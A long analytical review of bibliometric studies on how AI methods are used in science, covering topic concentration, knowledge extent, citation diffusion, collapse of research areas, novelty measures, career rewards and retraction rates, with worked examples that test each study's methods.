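Dividing H by ln n gives a standardised entropy, which is 0 when all papers are on one topic and 1 when all topics have equal shares. Suppose a field has four topics. If its non-AI papers are divided equally among them, H is 1.39 and the standardised value is 1. If 70% of its AI papers are on one topic and 10% on each of the rest, H is 0.94 and the standardised value is 0.68. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally popular topics that would have the same entropy, which is 4 for the non-AI papers and 2.6 for the AI papers. Castro-Torres and colleagues found lower standardised entropy for AI papers too.

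A small number of AI papers can look concentrated in a few venues by chance. This is less of a problem for topics, because a field has far fewer topics than journals. OpenAlex's 4,500 topics average roughly 100 per field across 46 fields. If 5,000 AI papers were spread at random across 100 equally popular topics, the top five would hold about 6.5% of them instead of 5%. Chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points only in a field with about 50 AI papers.

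The topic labels are a bigger worry. A catalogue entry such as "machine learning in materials science" would collect papers that share a method but study different materials. The supplement to Hao and colleagues' preprint lists "Artificial Intelligence" and "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition" among the most frequent subject labels of AI papers in the natural sciences. Labels like these make AI papers look concentrated even when their scientific questions vary.

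The top-five shares are also raw percentages, although Castro-Torres and colleagues adjusted most of their other comparisons for year, language and type of publication. Most AI papers are recent, but the other papers span two decades. Popular topics changed over that time, which could make the other papers look more varied.

### The distance to the farthest paper

Hao and colleagues avoided topic labels by giving each paper a SPECTER2 embedding and measuring how far a batch of papers reaches in that space. For papers with embeddings p₁ to pₙ and centroid c, they defined the knowledge extent as

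KE = the largest of the distances |pᵢ − c|

Knowledge extent is the straight-line distance from the centroid to the farthest paper. It is called a diameter, though it is closer to a radius. For five papers at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 1), the centroid is (1, 1). The four corner papers are farthest from it, at a distance of √2, so the knowledge extent is about 1.41.

A larger batch is more likely to include a distant paper, and the study had more than a hundred other papers for every AI paper. Hao and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each discipline, computed both extents, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Across all of science, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. AI papers had lower entropy in every discipline, meaning they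 clustered more in certain parts of the space. The methods section gives no formula for this entropy.

The subfield result is the most relevant to spread within fields. If medicine's AI papers were all about imaging, medicine as a whole would show a contraction even if those papers were as varied as other imaging papers. But most subfields also show a contraction, so the concentration of AI papers in certain subfields cannot fully explain the contraction in whole fields.

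The 4.63% figure is a difference in distance, although the paper's abstract describes it as AI adoption shrinking the volume of topics that scientists study. A circle with a radius 4.63% shorter has an area about 9% smaller, and the gap would be larger in more dimensions. More importantly, the figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Adding AI papers to a field hardly changes the distance to its farthest paper. The field as a whole would narrow only if AI papers replaced more unusual ones, which Hao and colleagues did not test.

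### Outliers, selection and age

Because knowledge extent is a maximum, one paper can determine it. If the paper at (1, 1) in the example were at (1, 6) instead and the other four stayed where they are, the centroid would move to (1, 2) and the extent would rise from 1.41 to 4.

Repeating the draw 1,000 times does not solve this problem. Suppose that one in 500 of a discipline's non-AI papers is an oddity, such as a garbled abstract or a history essay that an algorithm filed under medicine. About 86% of batches of 1,000 would contain at least one, so the oddities would determine the median extent. A classifier that accepts only papers resembling those in AI venues would keep most oddities out of the AI group. AI papers would then look narrower even if the other 99.8% of non-AI papers were no more varied than the AI papers. The average distance from the centroid would be less sensitive to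 outliers. Still, a few stray papers barely affect entropy, so the lower entropy of AI papers suggests that outliers are not the full explanation.

Selecting papers by their wording can separate AI papers from the rest of their field, and it may also narrow the AI group as a whole. If differences in method accounted for 9% of the average squared distance between papers, typical distances within a group that shares one method would be about 4.6% shorter (√0.91 ≈ 0.954), however varied the group's subjects were. Papers on X-ray crystallography or randomised trials might be just as narrow compared with everything else.

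The supplement makes this kind of comparison for citations, using papers with "nano" in their titles, but not for knowledge extent. The comparison by Castro-Torres and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because it groups all non-AI methods together. A sizeable minority of subfields showed no contraction, which counts against selection as the whole cause, because selection should narrow AI papers nearly everywhere.

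Publication dates could also matter, because the data run from 1980 to 2025. A batch of non-AI papers mixes topics from four decades, while most AI papers are probably from the last one. The supplement partly addresses this by repeating the analysis with only the 4.8 million papers from 2023 onwards, and AI papers again had the smaller extent. The result also held for papers listed in Web of Science, for cosine distance, and for embeddings reduced from 768 numbers to 135. But all these checks used the same AI labels and embedding model, so they don't address selection.

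None of this shows a trend over time. Researchers often try a new method first on the few problems where it obviously works, so its use can start narrow and broaden later. Bao and colleagues found that computational social science became a more distinct cluster until 2014 and then began to blend in. If AI papers had been 10% narrower than others in 2005 and 3% narrower in 2024, AI research would be broadening, but data pooled across those years could still show a gap of about 4.6%. Finding the gap again in recent papers shows that it has lasted, but doesn't show whether it is growing or closing.

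### Papers that cite the same work

One of Hao and colleagues' results points the other way. They measured the distance from a paper to the farthest of the first n papers that cite it. On average, this distance was 3.46% greater for AI papers than for other papers.

AI research can cover a narrower range of topics and still be cited across many fields. Imagine ten AI papers on similar subjects, each cited by cardiologists, geologists and chemists. The ten papers are close together, but the papers citing each one span a wide range of subjects, and these ranges overlap. The citing papers need not use AI themselves, so their range reflects who draws on AI research rather than how varied that research is. By this measure, AI papers are spreading slightly more widely than others.

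Hao and colleagues then measured "follow-on engagement", or how often the papers that cite the same work also cite one another. If n papers cite the original and there are k citations among them, then

EG = 2k / (n(n − 1)) × 100%

Five papers that cite the same paper form ten pairs, so two citations among them give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers in relative terms (for example, 7.8% instead of 10%). Hao and colleagues interpret this as a star-shaped pattern, in which many papers cite one popular AI paper but not one another, whereas an emerging field would form a dense network. They call this pattern "lonely crowds".

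However, popularity alone lowers this measure, because reference lists have limited room. If each citing paper cites one of the others on average, engagement is 20% for 11 citing papers but only 10% for 21. AI papers receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, so their engagement should be lower even if the researchers citing them behave no differently. The formula doesn't adjust for this, but comparing AI papers with other papers that have the same number of citations would.

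Wide families would also lower engagement. A cardiologist and a geologist who both cite a paper on neural networks have little reason to cite each other. Low engagement could therefore result from diffusion instead of crowding.

Hao and colleagues looked for overlapping research by sampling 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same work. In about 9% of the pairs, one paper also cited the other. The median distance between papers was 18.11% larger in pairs without such a citation, as one would expect if their subjects were less related. But the closest pairs without a citation were 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs with one. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers unaware of one another sometimes do overlapping research.

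There are more mundane explanations. The sample had ten times as many unlinked pairs as linked ones, and the minimum of a larger sample tends to be smaller. The data also came from a March 2025 version of OpenAlex, long before OpenAlex removed 17 million duplicate records. A preprint and its journal version cite the same works, rarely cite each other, and have almost identical embeddings. The comparison was also between linked and unlinked pairs, not between AI papers and others, so it is relevant to AI only through the doubtful difference in engagement.

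The supplement also reports that non-AI papers cite AI papers more often than AI papers do, and concludes that AI research is not a closed circle. This is weak evidence unless the figures are adjusted for the small number of AI papers. If 2% of later papers were AI papers, most citations to earlier AI work would come from the other 98%, even if each AI paper were 40 times as likely as a non-AI paper to cite it.

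Citations are spread more unequally among AI papers than among other papers, with Gini coefficients of 0.754 and 0.690. This means that two AI papers picked at random differ, on average, by 1.51 times the mean number of citations for AI papers, while two other papers differ by 1.38 times the mean for their group. The most cited 22.2% of AI papers received 80% of the citations to AI papers, and the most cited 54.1% received 95%.

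Some of the difference may come from the age of the papers, since AI research has grown quickly and so has a high proportion of new ones. Suppose that every new paper has two citations and every old one has 20. The Gini coefficient is 0.41 if half the papers are new and 0.51 if 80% are, even though papers of the same age have the same number of citations. Unequal citations also don't imply that research covers few topics, since the most cited papers could be on many different subjects.

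### Whether data availability explains the narrowing

Hao and colleagues suggest that AI papers gather on certain topics because researchers apply AI where the data it needs are plentiful. In the supplement, they test several possible causes across 1,883 topics. AI's share of a topic's papers had almost no correlation (below 0.1) with the topic's funding, or with the citations or disruption scores of its non-AI papers. A paper's disruption score is high when later papers cite it without also citing its references.

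To estimate how much data each topic had, the team counted words such as "data" and "dataset" in titles and abstracts. The correlation between this count and AI's share was 0.24 for 1980–2014, 0.36 for 2015–2022 and 0.43 from 2023. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between topics that the count can account for, rose from 6% to 18%.

Part of that correlation may be circular, because a paper that trains a neural network usually mentions a dataset. Suppose 80% of AI papers and 30% of other papers use the data words. A topic with no AI papers would score 30%, and one where a fifth of the papers use AI would score 40%, even if both had the same amount of data. The team used only non-AI papers to measure a topic's citations and disruption, but the supplement does not mention doing so for the data words. Counting the public datasets available for each topic would be a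 better test.

The team also sorted topics into ten tiers by data abundance and found that AI papers had a smaller knowledge extent in every tier. This makes the contraction more credible, but it weakens the explanation that AI papers are narrower because they gather on data-rich topics. If that were the reason, much of the gap should disappear when comparing topics with similar amounts of data. The explanation could still hold within each topic, if AI papers gather on the few problems that have good data.

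It is also unclear whether a narrow focus does any harm. Across 252 subfields, knowledge extent had almost no correlation with average citations or disruption. The supplement concludes that variety doesn't hinder a subfield, but the same correlations are no evidence that narrowness does.

### Computer science references and novelty

The references in AI papers are evidence of both concentration and breadth. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that almost 75% of AI papers cite computer science, nearly as many as cite at least one of the other outside fields. But a single reference is enough to count, and it may only credit the source of a method.

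The same reference can make a paper look novel. Ding and colleagues measured "recombinant novelty", which is high when a paper cites journals that other papers rarely cite together. They also recorded whether a paper introduced a phrase new to the scientific record that at least one other paper later reused. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely AI papers were than non-AI papers to do well on each measure, after adjusting for field, year, number of authors and similar factors.

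| | In the top tenth for recombinant novelty | Introduced a new phrase |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | +16.1 | +5.0 |
| Papers applying an existing AI model | +19.1 | +2.3 |
| Papers adapting a model to their field | +12.0 | +10.2 |
| Papers developing new AI methods | +10.3 | +7.3 |

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the first advantage may be largely mechanical for papers that apply an existing model. A biologist who uses a computer vision program has to cite both biology and computer science, and that combination is unusual in biology whether or not the findings are. This objection applies less to new phrases, and on that measure papers that apply an existing model have almost no advantage. Before adjustment, AI papers as a whole were slightly less likely than other papers to introduce a new phrase (20.6% against 22.4%). Researchers who rework a model for a problem in their own field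 show the clearest sign of new ideas.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues measured novelty only from the text of titles and abstracts. They collected about 3 million papers published between 2000 and 2022 in 80 fields, and had novelty data for 1.4 million. The odds of introducing a new word were 8% higher for AI papers, and the odds were 12% higher for a new phrase, 12% for a new pair of words and 22% for a new pair of phrases. AI papers also differed slightly more from the most similar paper of the previous five years.

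The advantage varied widely between fields. AI papers did well on novelty in research on cancer imaging and drug targets, but showed little or no advantage in project estimation. Bianchini and colleagues chose fields with a lot of AI research or a large output, and AI papers made up about 35% of their sample, so the averages don't represent science as a whole. Some of the new words are names of programs, such as DeepDTA and ClassyFire. AI researchers routinely name their models, which raises the count of new words whether or not the ideas behind them are new.

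Chen, Ho and colleagues, in *The Philosopher's Stone for Science*, tried to separate the effects of breadth and concentration on novelty. They compared AI and non-AI papers among 93 million published from 2000 to 2021, using a novelty score based on unusual combinations of references. The typical AI paper scored 0.69 standard deviations higher than the typical non-AI paper, and the gap was 0.76 at the 90th percentile. AI papers had 53% more references to other fields, which raised their scores, but the references went to a smaller range of fields, mainly computer science, engineering and psychology, which lowered their scores.

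AI papers also had 102% more references to their own field. This is evidence against AI researchers forming an enclave, although some of those references may be to other AI papers. The evidence on disruption conflicts. Chen and colleagues found that the typical AI paper was more disruptive than its non-AI counterpart, but the supplement reports lower average disruption for AI papers.

A group of papers can have higher novelty scores and a smaller knowledge extent, because novelty compares each paper with earlier work, while knowledge extent compares the papers in the group with one another. Suppose 100 laboratories each publish a paper in the same year that applies a neural network to a different kind of tissue slide for the first time. Each paper could score well for novelty, but together they would cover a small area. Growth can therefore be concentrated on a few topics even when most of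 the papers are new in some respect.

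## Citation evidence on scientific bubbles and their collapse

Research may gather on a few topics because a good method works best there, or because those topics are a fad. A fad should eventually lose its readers, and citations show when that happens. Kang and colleagues tested whether a research area is more likely to lose its readers abruptly if its ideas have stayed within a small circle of people and subjects. They studied only biomedicine, so the implications for AI depend on how the test works and on how earlier fads in AI ended.

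### Two spaces and a diffusion index

Kang and colleagues used Doc2vec to give every paper two embeddings of 100 numbers each. Doc2vec normally computes embeddings from a document's words, but they replaced the words with other information.

For the first embedding, Kang and colleagues used the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to each paper. Papers with related headings lie close together in this "scientific space", even if they share few headings. In one of their examples, two papers on repairing heart muscle share only 13% of their combined headings but have a cosine similarity of 0.84.

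The second is a "social space", where papers lie close together if the same people wrote them or if their authors have collaborators in common.

The diffusion index is the average cosine distance between a research area's papers and the papers that cite them:

D = average of (1 − cos(cited paper, citing paper))

The social index is the average social distance of all citations an area receives in a given year and the year before. Suppose an area receives three citations, one from the original laboratory (distance 0.05), one from a laboratory that shares some co-authors with it (0.25), and one from strangers (0.90). Its social index is 0.40. Without the strangers' citation, it would be 0.15.

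Each area has a separate index for each space. Research on a breast cancer drug could score high in social space and low in scientific space if laboratories all over the world cited it but all studied breast cancer.

### What counts as a collapse

Kang and colleagues built subfields from 28,504 "seed" papers by taking the articles that PubMed, the main biomedical research database, lists as similar to each one. Half of these subfields had 102 papers or fewer by 2019.

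They then compared each year's citations with those of two years earlier. If c(t) is the number of citations that a subfield receives in year t, the change is

Δ(t) = c(t) − c(t − 2)

They standardised this change by subtracting the subfield's average change and dividing by the standard deviation of its changes:

z(t) = (Δ(t) − average Δ) / standard deviation of Δ

A subfield counted as collapsed, or "burst", if its z fell below −2.64 (the lowest 0.5% of all values), its average z in later years was negative, and its citations peaked before 2019, the last year of the data. By this definition, 4,480 subfields (15.7%) collapsed.

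Suppose a subfield's citations fall from 150 to 90 in two years, a change of −60. If its average change is +5 and the standard deviation is 20, z is (−60 − 5)/20 = −3.25, and the fall counts as a collapse. In a more volatile subfield with a standard deviation of 40, the same fall gives a z of only −1.6. A fall therefore counts as a collapse if it is extreme for its subfield, whatever its absolute size.

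The definition's cut-off is a percentile, so some subfields would count as collapsed even in a period when nothing dramatic happened. The 15.7% therefore doesn't measure how often science naturally produces bubbles. The average and standard deviation also cover a subfield's whole history up to 2019, so nobody could have calculated z at the time of the fall.

Young subfields can't meet the threshold for collapse, a z below −2.64. Among N values, none can lie more than (N − 1)/√N sample standard deviations below the average. That limit is 2.47 for eight values and 2.67 for nine, so a subfield needs at least nine two-year changes, or about eleven years of citations, before it can count as collapsed.

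### A heart paper and a cancer paper

Kang and colleagues illustrated the index with two well-known papers. In the first, from 2002, the cardiologist Piero Anversa's group suggested that the heart contains stem cells that could regenerate its muscle. The second, from 2000, described a mechanism that restrains the immune system, and it helped launch modern cancer immunotherapy.

| | Cardiac stem cell paper | Cancer immunotherapy paper |
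|---|---|---|
| Citations by the end of 2019 | 887 | 2,469 |
| Share received in the first five years | 55.4% | 11.6% |
| Correlation between time since publication and scientific distance | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between time since publication and social distance | 0.01 | 0.47 |

After five years, the heart paper had about 490 citations and the cancer paper about 290. But the later papers citing the heart paper were no more distant from it in subject or social circle than the early ones, while citations to the cancer paper came from steadily more distant groups and topics. Two of the scientists behind this line of cancer research, Tasuku Honjo and James Allison, won a Nobel Prize in 2018.

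These cases illustrate what the index measures, but they are poor evidence that it can forecast anything, because Kang and colleagues already knew how both cases had ended. Other laboratories could not replicate the early findings of the heart research, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. Citations might have fallen just as sharply after such a scandal even if the work had spread widely.

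### How much warning poor diffusion gives

The full set of subfields provides a better test. Kang and colleagues ranked subfields of the same age in the same year by their social diffusion. They estimated that 77.5% of subfields in the lowest tenth would reach 20 years without collapsing, compared with 86.3% in the middle 80% and 90.9% in the highest tenth.

The difference is clear, but it would predict collapse poorly. If subfields kept their rank throughout, predicting collapse for each one in the lowest tenth would be wrong more than three times out of four. It would also miss about 84% of all collapses, because the middle group is eight times as large as the lowest tenth and more than one in eight of its members collapse.

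Kang and colleagues also modeled the odds that a subfield collapses in a given year, adjusting for its age, size, growth, citations, retractions and other factors. The odds are 74% higher (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%) for a subfield with social diffusion one standard deviation below the mean than for one with diffusion one standard deviation above it. The absolute risk is still small. If about 0.4% of subfields collapse in an average year, the model implies a yearly risk of roughly 0.5% for the less diffused subfield and 0.3% for the more diffused one.

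In the same model, a surge in recent citations is a much stronger predictor of collapse. If a subfield's citations over the past two years doubled while its all-time total stayed the same, its odds of collapse would rise nearly sevenfold. Some of this increase is simple arithmetic, since citations can fall a long way only from a high level. Inequality in citations, which is also found among AI papers, did not consistently predict collapse.

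Kang and colleagues concluded that limited social diffusion predicts collapse more strongly than limited scientific diffusion, but this ranking depends on how they defined subfields. In the supplement to their preprint, they repeated the analysis with three other definitions. The table uses their coefficients to show how much the odds of collapse rise when diffusion falls from one standard deviation above the mean to one below.

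| How the subfields were defined | Scientific diffusion | Social diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed's lists of similar articles | 50% | 74% |
| The nearest papers in scientific space, same number | 68% | 27% |
| The nearest papers in scientific space, twice the number | 78% | 43% |
| PubMed's lists, with each paper in only one subfield | 44% | 39% |

Low diffusion precedes collapse in every row, so the basic finding is fairly solid. But the 74% figure is the highest of the four social estimates, and in the other three rows scientific diffusion has a larger effect than social diffusion. All three of those alternatives used scientific space to redraw the subfields, which may have favoured scientific diffusion. Even so, there is little reason to treat the social index as better.

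### Why narrow research might collapse

Duede and Evans (2024) offer an explanation in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*; James Evans is also one of Kang's co-authors. Scientists who share methods, data and collaborators understand and trust one another's work, but they also tend to share the same mistakes. When one group confirms another's result, the agreement may come from their common assumptions, and the result may fail when tested under different conditions. These scientists' confidence therefore grows faster than the evidence justifies.

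Kang and colleagues' data on elite scientists fit this account. Their estimates imply that a subfield has a 13% chance of collapse if elite scientists write none of its papers and a 20% chance if they write 40% of them. But elite scientists may be drawn to risky subjects, which would collapse more often no matter who worked on them.

A fall in citations can also have a harmless cause. Researchers often stop citing a discovery once it is in textbooks, or a method once it comes with standard software. Kang and colleagues found that collapsed subfields had less potential for use in clinical studies, which suggests that many of them faded for reasons other than success. But their measure of potential was an estimate from a program that predicts whether clinical papers will cite a piece of research.

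The choice of subfields also limits the result. All the seed papers came from elite American life scientists and appeared between 1970 and 2002. Areas that formed around unknown researchers, or outside the United States, are included only if they resemble one of those papers. Attention might rise and fall differently in engineering, where a working product can keep a method in use, or in the humanities, where citations build up slowly.

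Kang and colleagues also found that research in a subfield does not end quickly when attention to it collapses. New grants peaked about seven years before the collapse, but papers in more than 80% of collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants afterwards. A count of papers could therefore look healthy for years after other researchers had stopped citing the work.

### Rises and falls within AI research

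AI research has lost favour before. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that the use of AI methods peaked in the late 1960s. Sustained growth did not begin until the late 1980s, and at first it was limited to the physical sciences and engineering. They connect this pattern with the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding fell sharply.

The 1960s peak appeared with all three versions of the prompt, but the same language model produced all three results. Human coders checked only abstracts from 2012 onwards, so the model's accuracy on abstracts from the 1960s is unknown. So few papers must have used AI then that a few dozen errors could make a visible bump. The peak agrees with the known history of AI, but would be weak evidence without it.

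Duede and Evans describe one of the larger reversals in AI research. For decades, most AI researchers worked on symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. These systems did well at chess and at proving theorems, which have clear rules and precise goals. Their early success drew interest and funding away from neural networks, which needed more data and computing power than anyone had at the time. But symbolic systems generalised poorly to problems without clear rules, and neural networks overtook them once computers improved.

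Expert systems, the best-known commercial product of the symbolic approach, applied hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers had collected from specialists, for example to diagnose infections. Companies invested heavily in them in the 1980s but had largely lost interest by the early 1990s, because the rules were expensive to maintain and failed on unforeseen cases. Yet the use of AI methods in the physical sciences and engineering began its long rise during those years.

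Duede and Evans conclude from this history that scientists sensibly try a new method first on the problems that suit it best, so early results make the method look more general than it is. Returns then diminish as the easy cases run out. Likewise, if current AI papers in a field concentrate on problems with plentiful data, as Hao and colleagues suggest, their success is a poor guide to how well AI will work on the field's other problems.

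In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) show more recent reversals. They used software to extract keywords from 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. The annual number of papers rose about eightfold, from 2,445 to 19,800.

Some topics grew far more abruptly than that. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, a type of image generator, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Research on reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, grew about ninefold over the whole period, only slightly faster than the conferences did.

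Other topics peaked while the conferences kept growing. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, neural machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has stayed at a lower, steady level since 2022. ACL published three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the topic's share fell by more than two-thirds. At CVPR, a conference on computer vision, neural radiance fields (a way to build a 3D scene from photographs) peaked at 31 papers in 2023 and then declined. With counts this small, a drop of five or six papers could be chance.

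Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge. They flagged a topic in 2022 if it was new, had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the two latest yearly intervals, had appeared at three or more of the five conferences, and had between 5 and 300 papers a year. They counted a topic as having surged if its annual number of papers had at least tripled from the 2022 level by 2025.

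| | Surged by 2025 | Did not surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| All topics | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the flagged topics, 27% surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics. The test was not entirely blind, because Khanbayov and Kurban fixed the thresholds using data up to 2021 but chose the four criteria after looking at five famous cases, including language models and another topic that took off only after 2022.

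Early growth across several conferences was usually followed by neither a surge nor a collapse. Among the 52 flagged topics that did not surge, papers on contrastive learning, a way to train models by comparing examples, reached 2.1 times their 2022 number, and those on offline reinforcement learning reached 1.6 times. The total number of papers at the conferences grew 2.3-fold over the same three years, so these topics probably lost some of their share even though they attracted more papers than before.

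### How a technique can collapse while the field grows

Suppose a field publishes 200 AI papers in one year, of which 120 use technique A and 80 use various others. Five years later it publishes 500, of which 30 use technique A, 350 use a new technique B and 120 use others. The annual number of papers using technique A has fallen by three-quarters, while the field's annual total of AI papers has grown 2.5-fold.

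Whether a subfield collapsed depends on how an analyst defines subfields. If researchers switch techniques but keep working on the same problem, an analyst who treats each technique as a subfield will see a collapse and a boom, while one who defines subfields by problem may see only a change of tools. Researchers probably made such a switch from neural radiance fields to 3D Gaussian splatting, a newer way to represent scenes. As papers on neural radiance fields declined, CVPR began to publish papers on Gaussian splatting, and it published about 38 in 2025.

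Sometimes a tool stays much the same and only its name changes. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, "pre-trained language models" peaked as a topic at ACL in 2021 and was then absorbed into the broader label "large language models". In a keyword count, this would look like the end of a research area, although many of the same people were doing similar work under the new name.

To distinguish turnover from a bubble, an analyst could track what researchers who published on AI technique A worked on in the five years after its peak. If most of those who gave up A used technique B on the same problem, A's decline may simply be progress. If they dropped AI and returned to their earlier methods, or abandoned the problem because A's results had not held up, the early enthusiasm was probably misplaced.

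Rapid turnover in techniques is therefore poor evidence of whether AI research as a whole will collapse, and growth in the field is equally poor evidence that any one technique will last. A hospital that builds its research programme around one technique could be left with obsolete skills and software even while AI research is growing rapidly.

### Scientific ideas in general now spread less widely

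An analyst needs to know how far other ideas spread before treating poor diffusion as a special weakness of AI papers. In *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, Berkes and Gaetani (2026) followed about 42,000 biomedical concepts that first appeared between 1980 and 2009. They counted a term from a medical thesaurus as a new concept if no earlier abstract in their data contained it.

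For each concept, they embedded the abstracts of papers that used it within a year of its first appearance and of papers that adopted it within ten years. They measured breadth as the median cosine distance between the two groups. This measure is similar to Kang and colleagues' scientific index, but it tracks the use of a term instead of citations.

The distance was about 0.06 smaller for concepts introduced in 2009 than for those introduced in 1980, roughly half a standard deviation. When Berkes and Gaetani replaced the real adopters with random papers from the same years and subject areas, the distances rose slightly over time, so the decline does not come from biomedical papers becoming more alike.

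Berkes and Gaetani attribute much of the narrowing to language. As knowledge accumulates, scientists build on more layers of earlier work and describe their results in more technical terms, which outsiders find harder to understand and apply. The share of common words in the abstracts that introduced new concepts fell from 83.4% in 1980–1994 to 79.3% in 1995–2009. Concepts introduced in more accessible language spread more widely, though they may also be easier to use for other reasons.

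In their supplement, Kang and colleagues report what looks like the opposite trend, with the distance between highly cited papers and the papers citing them tending to increase up to 2019. But they followed the same papers as they aged, whereas Berkes and Gaetani compared concepts of different generations over the same ten-year span. An idea can spread farther as it ages and still not spread as far in ten years as an idea from 1980 did.

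This baseline covers only the health and life sciences, and it ends with ideas from 2009, before the current growth in AI. Still, if recent AI papers in medicine have a lower diffusion index than medical papers from the 1980s, the same may be true of all recent medical papers. AI papers should therefore be compared with other papers of the same age, field and year.

In the only comparison of this kind, Hao and colleagues found that papers citing an AI paper reach slightly farther in subject matter than those citing other papers in the natural sciences. If that holds for typical citations as well as the most distant ones, AI research does not have the poor scientific diffusion that preceded collapses in biomedicine. Their result does not cover social distance, so the citing papers could still come from a connected group of authors even if they span many subjects.

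### What a test on AI would require

In a short summary of their study for general readers, Kang and colleagues call applying the method outside biomedicine "a natural extension". Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide some background for AI in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They compared five branches of AI using 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024, and found that knowledge was spreading faster and that all five branches relied more on other disciplines. But these branches are far too broad for a test of collapse, because computer vision as a whole could thrive while dozens of its techniques gained and lost popularity.

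A proper test would need hundreds or thousands of small subfields, such as the use of neural networks to read heart scans. The seed papers should be a random sample of AI papers, because seeds from famous laboratories would over-represent areas that had already attracted attention. Each AI subfield should be compared with a non-AI subfield from the same discipline that has a similar age, size and recent growth in citations.

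The scientific space would need a new source of information, since medical subject headings do not cover physics or economics. SPECTER2 would be a bad choice because it was trained on citations, and the diffusion index measures the distance between citing and cited papers. A model trained only on text would avoid this circularity. The social space would need reliable author records, because a database that merges two people with the same name makes their separate social circles look like one.

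The definition of collapse would also need to account for the growth of AI research. Suppose citations to a subfield rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a year while citations to all AI papers rise from 10,000 to 30,000. The subfield's share falls from 10% to 4%, but Kang and colleagues' formula would show a gain. An analyst could instead apply the formula to each subfield's share of all AI citations. The citation counts should all come from the same version of the database, since better record-keeping alone can raise the total, as it did at OpenAlex.

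An analyst could already calculate the diffusion index for current AI subfields and publish a list of those at greatest risk, but a subfield first cited in 2023 could not meet the definition of collapse until the early 2030s. Older areas, such as the neural networks for image recognition that spread after 2012, have records long enough to test sooner. Those records would also show whether researchers who left a technique had moved on to a better one or given up on AI.

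## Career rewards, retractions and mass-produced papers

Researchers may take up AI because it solves their problems, or because it helps their careers. Hao and colleagues found that natural scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations. Rewards that large could encourage hurried or even fraudulent work. Part of the growth in AI papers would then come from papers that add little to knowledge.

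### Why AI users publish more

Prolific scientists are more likely to be classed as AI users even if AI does not increase their output. In their career analysis, Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI scientist. Suppose each paper has a 1% chance of involving AI, whoever writes it. Someone with five papers then has a 4.9% chance of counting as an AI scientist, and someone with 50 has a 39.5% chance. If a field has 900 scientists with five papers and 100 with 50, its AI scientists average 26 papers each and the others eight. The ratio is 3.3, slightly higher than the one Hao and colleagues found, even though AI has no effect on output in this example.

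Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison among scientists with similar early careers, and the advantages remained. They conclude that AI contributes to these advantages, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Matching early careers removes only some of the selection bias, because two scientists who start alike can diverge later. One may get a large laboratory and publish more papers of every kind, including some on AI.

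Junior scientists who use AI also lead their first project sooner, after 7.33 years on average compared with 8.70 for those who don't. Differences in when they started could explain some of this gap, because the analysis leaves out anyone who was still publishing after 2022. A scientist who started in 2012 is included only if they took ten years or less, while one who started in 1985 could have taken 30. Most AI papers are recent, so AI users probably started later on average and had fewer years before the cutoff.

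A doctoral student choosing a method may not care whether AI causes these advantages, as long as AI users seem to do well. AI papers also have fewer authors, 5.6 on average compared with 6.9 for other papers, so each author shares the credit with fewer people. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that more than half of AI papers in every field except education were cited at least once within three years. They call the citation advantage of AI papers unwarranted, but they did not measure the papers' quality.

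Such rewards could tempt a researcher to run a weak model on convenient data instead of spending two years on an experiment, but they could also attract capable people. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers were over-represented in the most-cited quarter of journals and under-represented in the bottom half. One would expect the opposite if most AI papers in the natural sciences were filler.

### How many AI papers publishers retract

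A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, because of misconduct or serious error. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimated retraction rates for AI papers and other papers, adjusting for year, language and type of publication.

| Domain | Fields where AI papers had the highest retraction rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | All | Education: 12.3 per 1,000 AI papers |
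| Health sciences | All except veterinary science | Dentistry: 0.92 per 1,000 AI papers, 0.44 for others |
| Life sciences | 6 of 10 | |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4 of 17 | |

The physical sciences are the main exception. Castro-Torres and colleagues point out that researchers there develop AI methods as well as use them, so reviewers may be better at recognising a bad model. But a field can have a small gap between AI papers and others and still have many retractions. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found 34 retractions per 10,000 papers in electrical engineering and computer science, about ten times the rate in physics.

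Even the retraction rate in education is far too low to explain the growth in AI papers. Suppose a field's AI papers rise from 100 a year to 500, a 400% increase. If publishers retract 1.2% of the later papers and none of the earlier ones, 494 remain and the increase is 394%. Publishers would have to retract 400 of the 500 to cancel the growth.

The retraction rate for a single year can be higher than the average. Zhou and colleagues found an average of 11.82 retractions per 10,000 papers for 2000 to 2024, but 42.58 for papers published in 2022. If the rate for AI papers in education exceeded its average by the same ratio in the worst year, publishers would retract 4.4% of that year's papers, and growth in the example would still be 378%.

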